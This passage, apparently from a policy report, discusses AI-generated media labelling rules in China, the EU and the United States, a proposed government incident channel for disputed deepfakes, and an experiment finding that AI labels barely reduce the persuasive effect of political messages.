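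Both governments would want to correct that mistake, and they could do so through the incident channel they announced in September 2026. They could also agree in advance on a digital signature for official messages, which a recipient can check but a forger cannot copy. Each side would only have to say truthfully whether a particular recording came from its own government, not promise to stop its propaganda. A government that had made the fake would have a reason to lie, so the channel would work best against forgeries by outsiders.

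### Labels in China, Europe and the United States

All three powers have begun to require labels on AI-generated media. Since September 2025, China has required a visible notice and hidden data in the file that identifies AI as the source. Platforms must look for the hidden data and warn users. Similar duties began to apply in the European Union in August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems. Developers must make AI output detectable by machines, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. The United States has left the matter mostly to its states. California requires large AI providers to put hidden data in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects it.

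The Chinese and EU rules overlap mainly on the hidden mark, because it records where a file came from regardless of whether its message is true. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI, co-sponsored by China, that encouraged tools such as watermarks and labels. So far, though, China and the EU have acted in parallel. Each wrote its rules for its own reasons and would probably have done so without the other.

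Their purposes also differ. A Chinese user may ask for a file without a visible label, but the provider must then record who asked and keep that record for at least six months. The record could help police find a fraudster or a critic of the government. An agreement on marks would be safer for users if it covered only the fact that AI made the file, and not who requested it.

Labels will do little against persuasion. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinion by almost 10 points whether or not a label attributed them to AI, even though most readers believed the label. Labels are more useful for factual questions, such as whether an image of an explosion came from a camera or an AI model. But criminals and intelligence services will remove the marks that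 identify AI content or use open-weight models that never add them, so a missing mark doesn't prove that content is authentic.

A common technical format would still help honest users, because an American platform could then recognise a video made with a Chinese tool, and vice versa. For now, a file with a valid Chinese label may reach an American user without any warning. Engineers could settle the format in an international standards body, where both countries already have members. The work has some support outside government, because companies would not have to build a separate system for each market.
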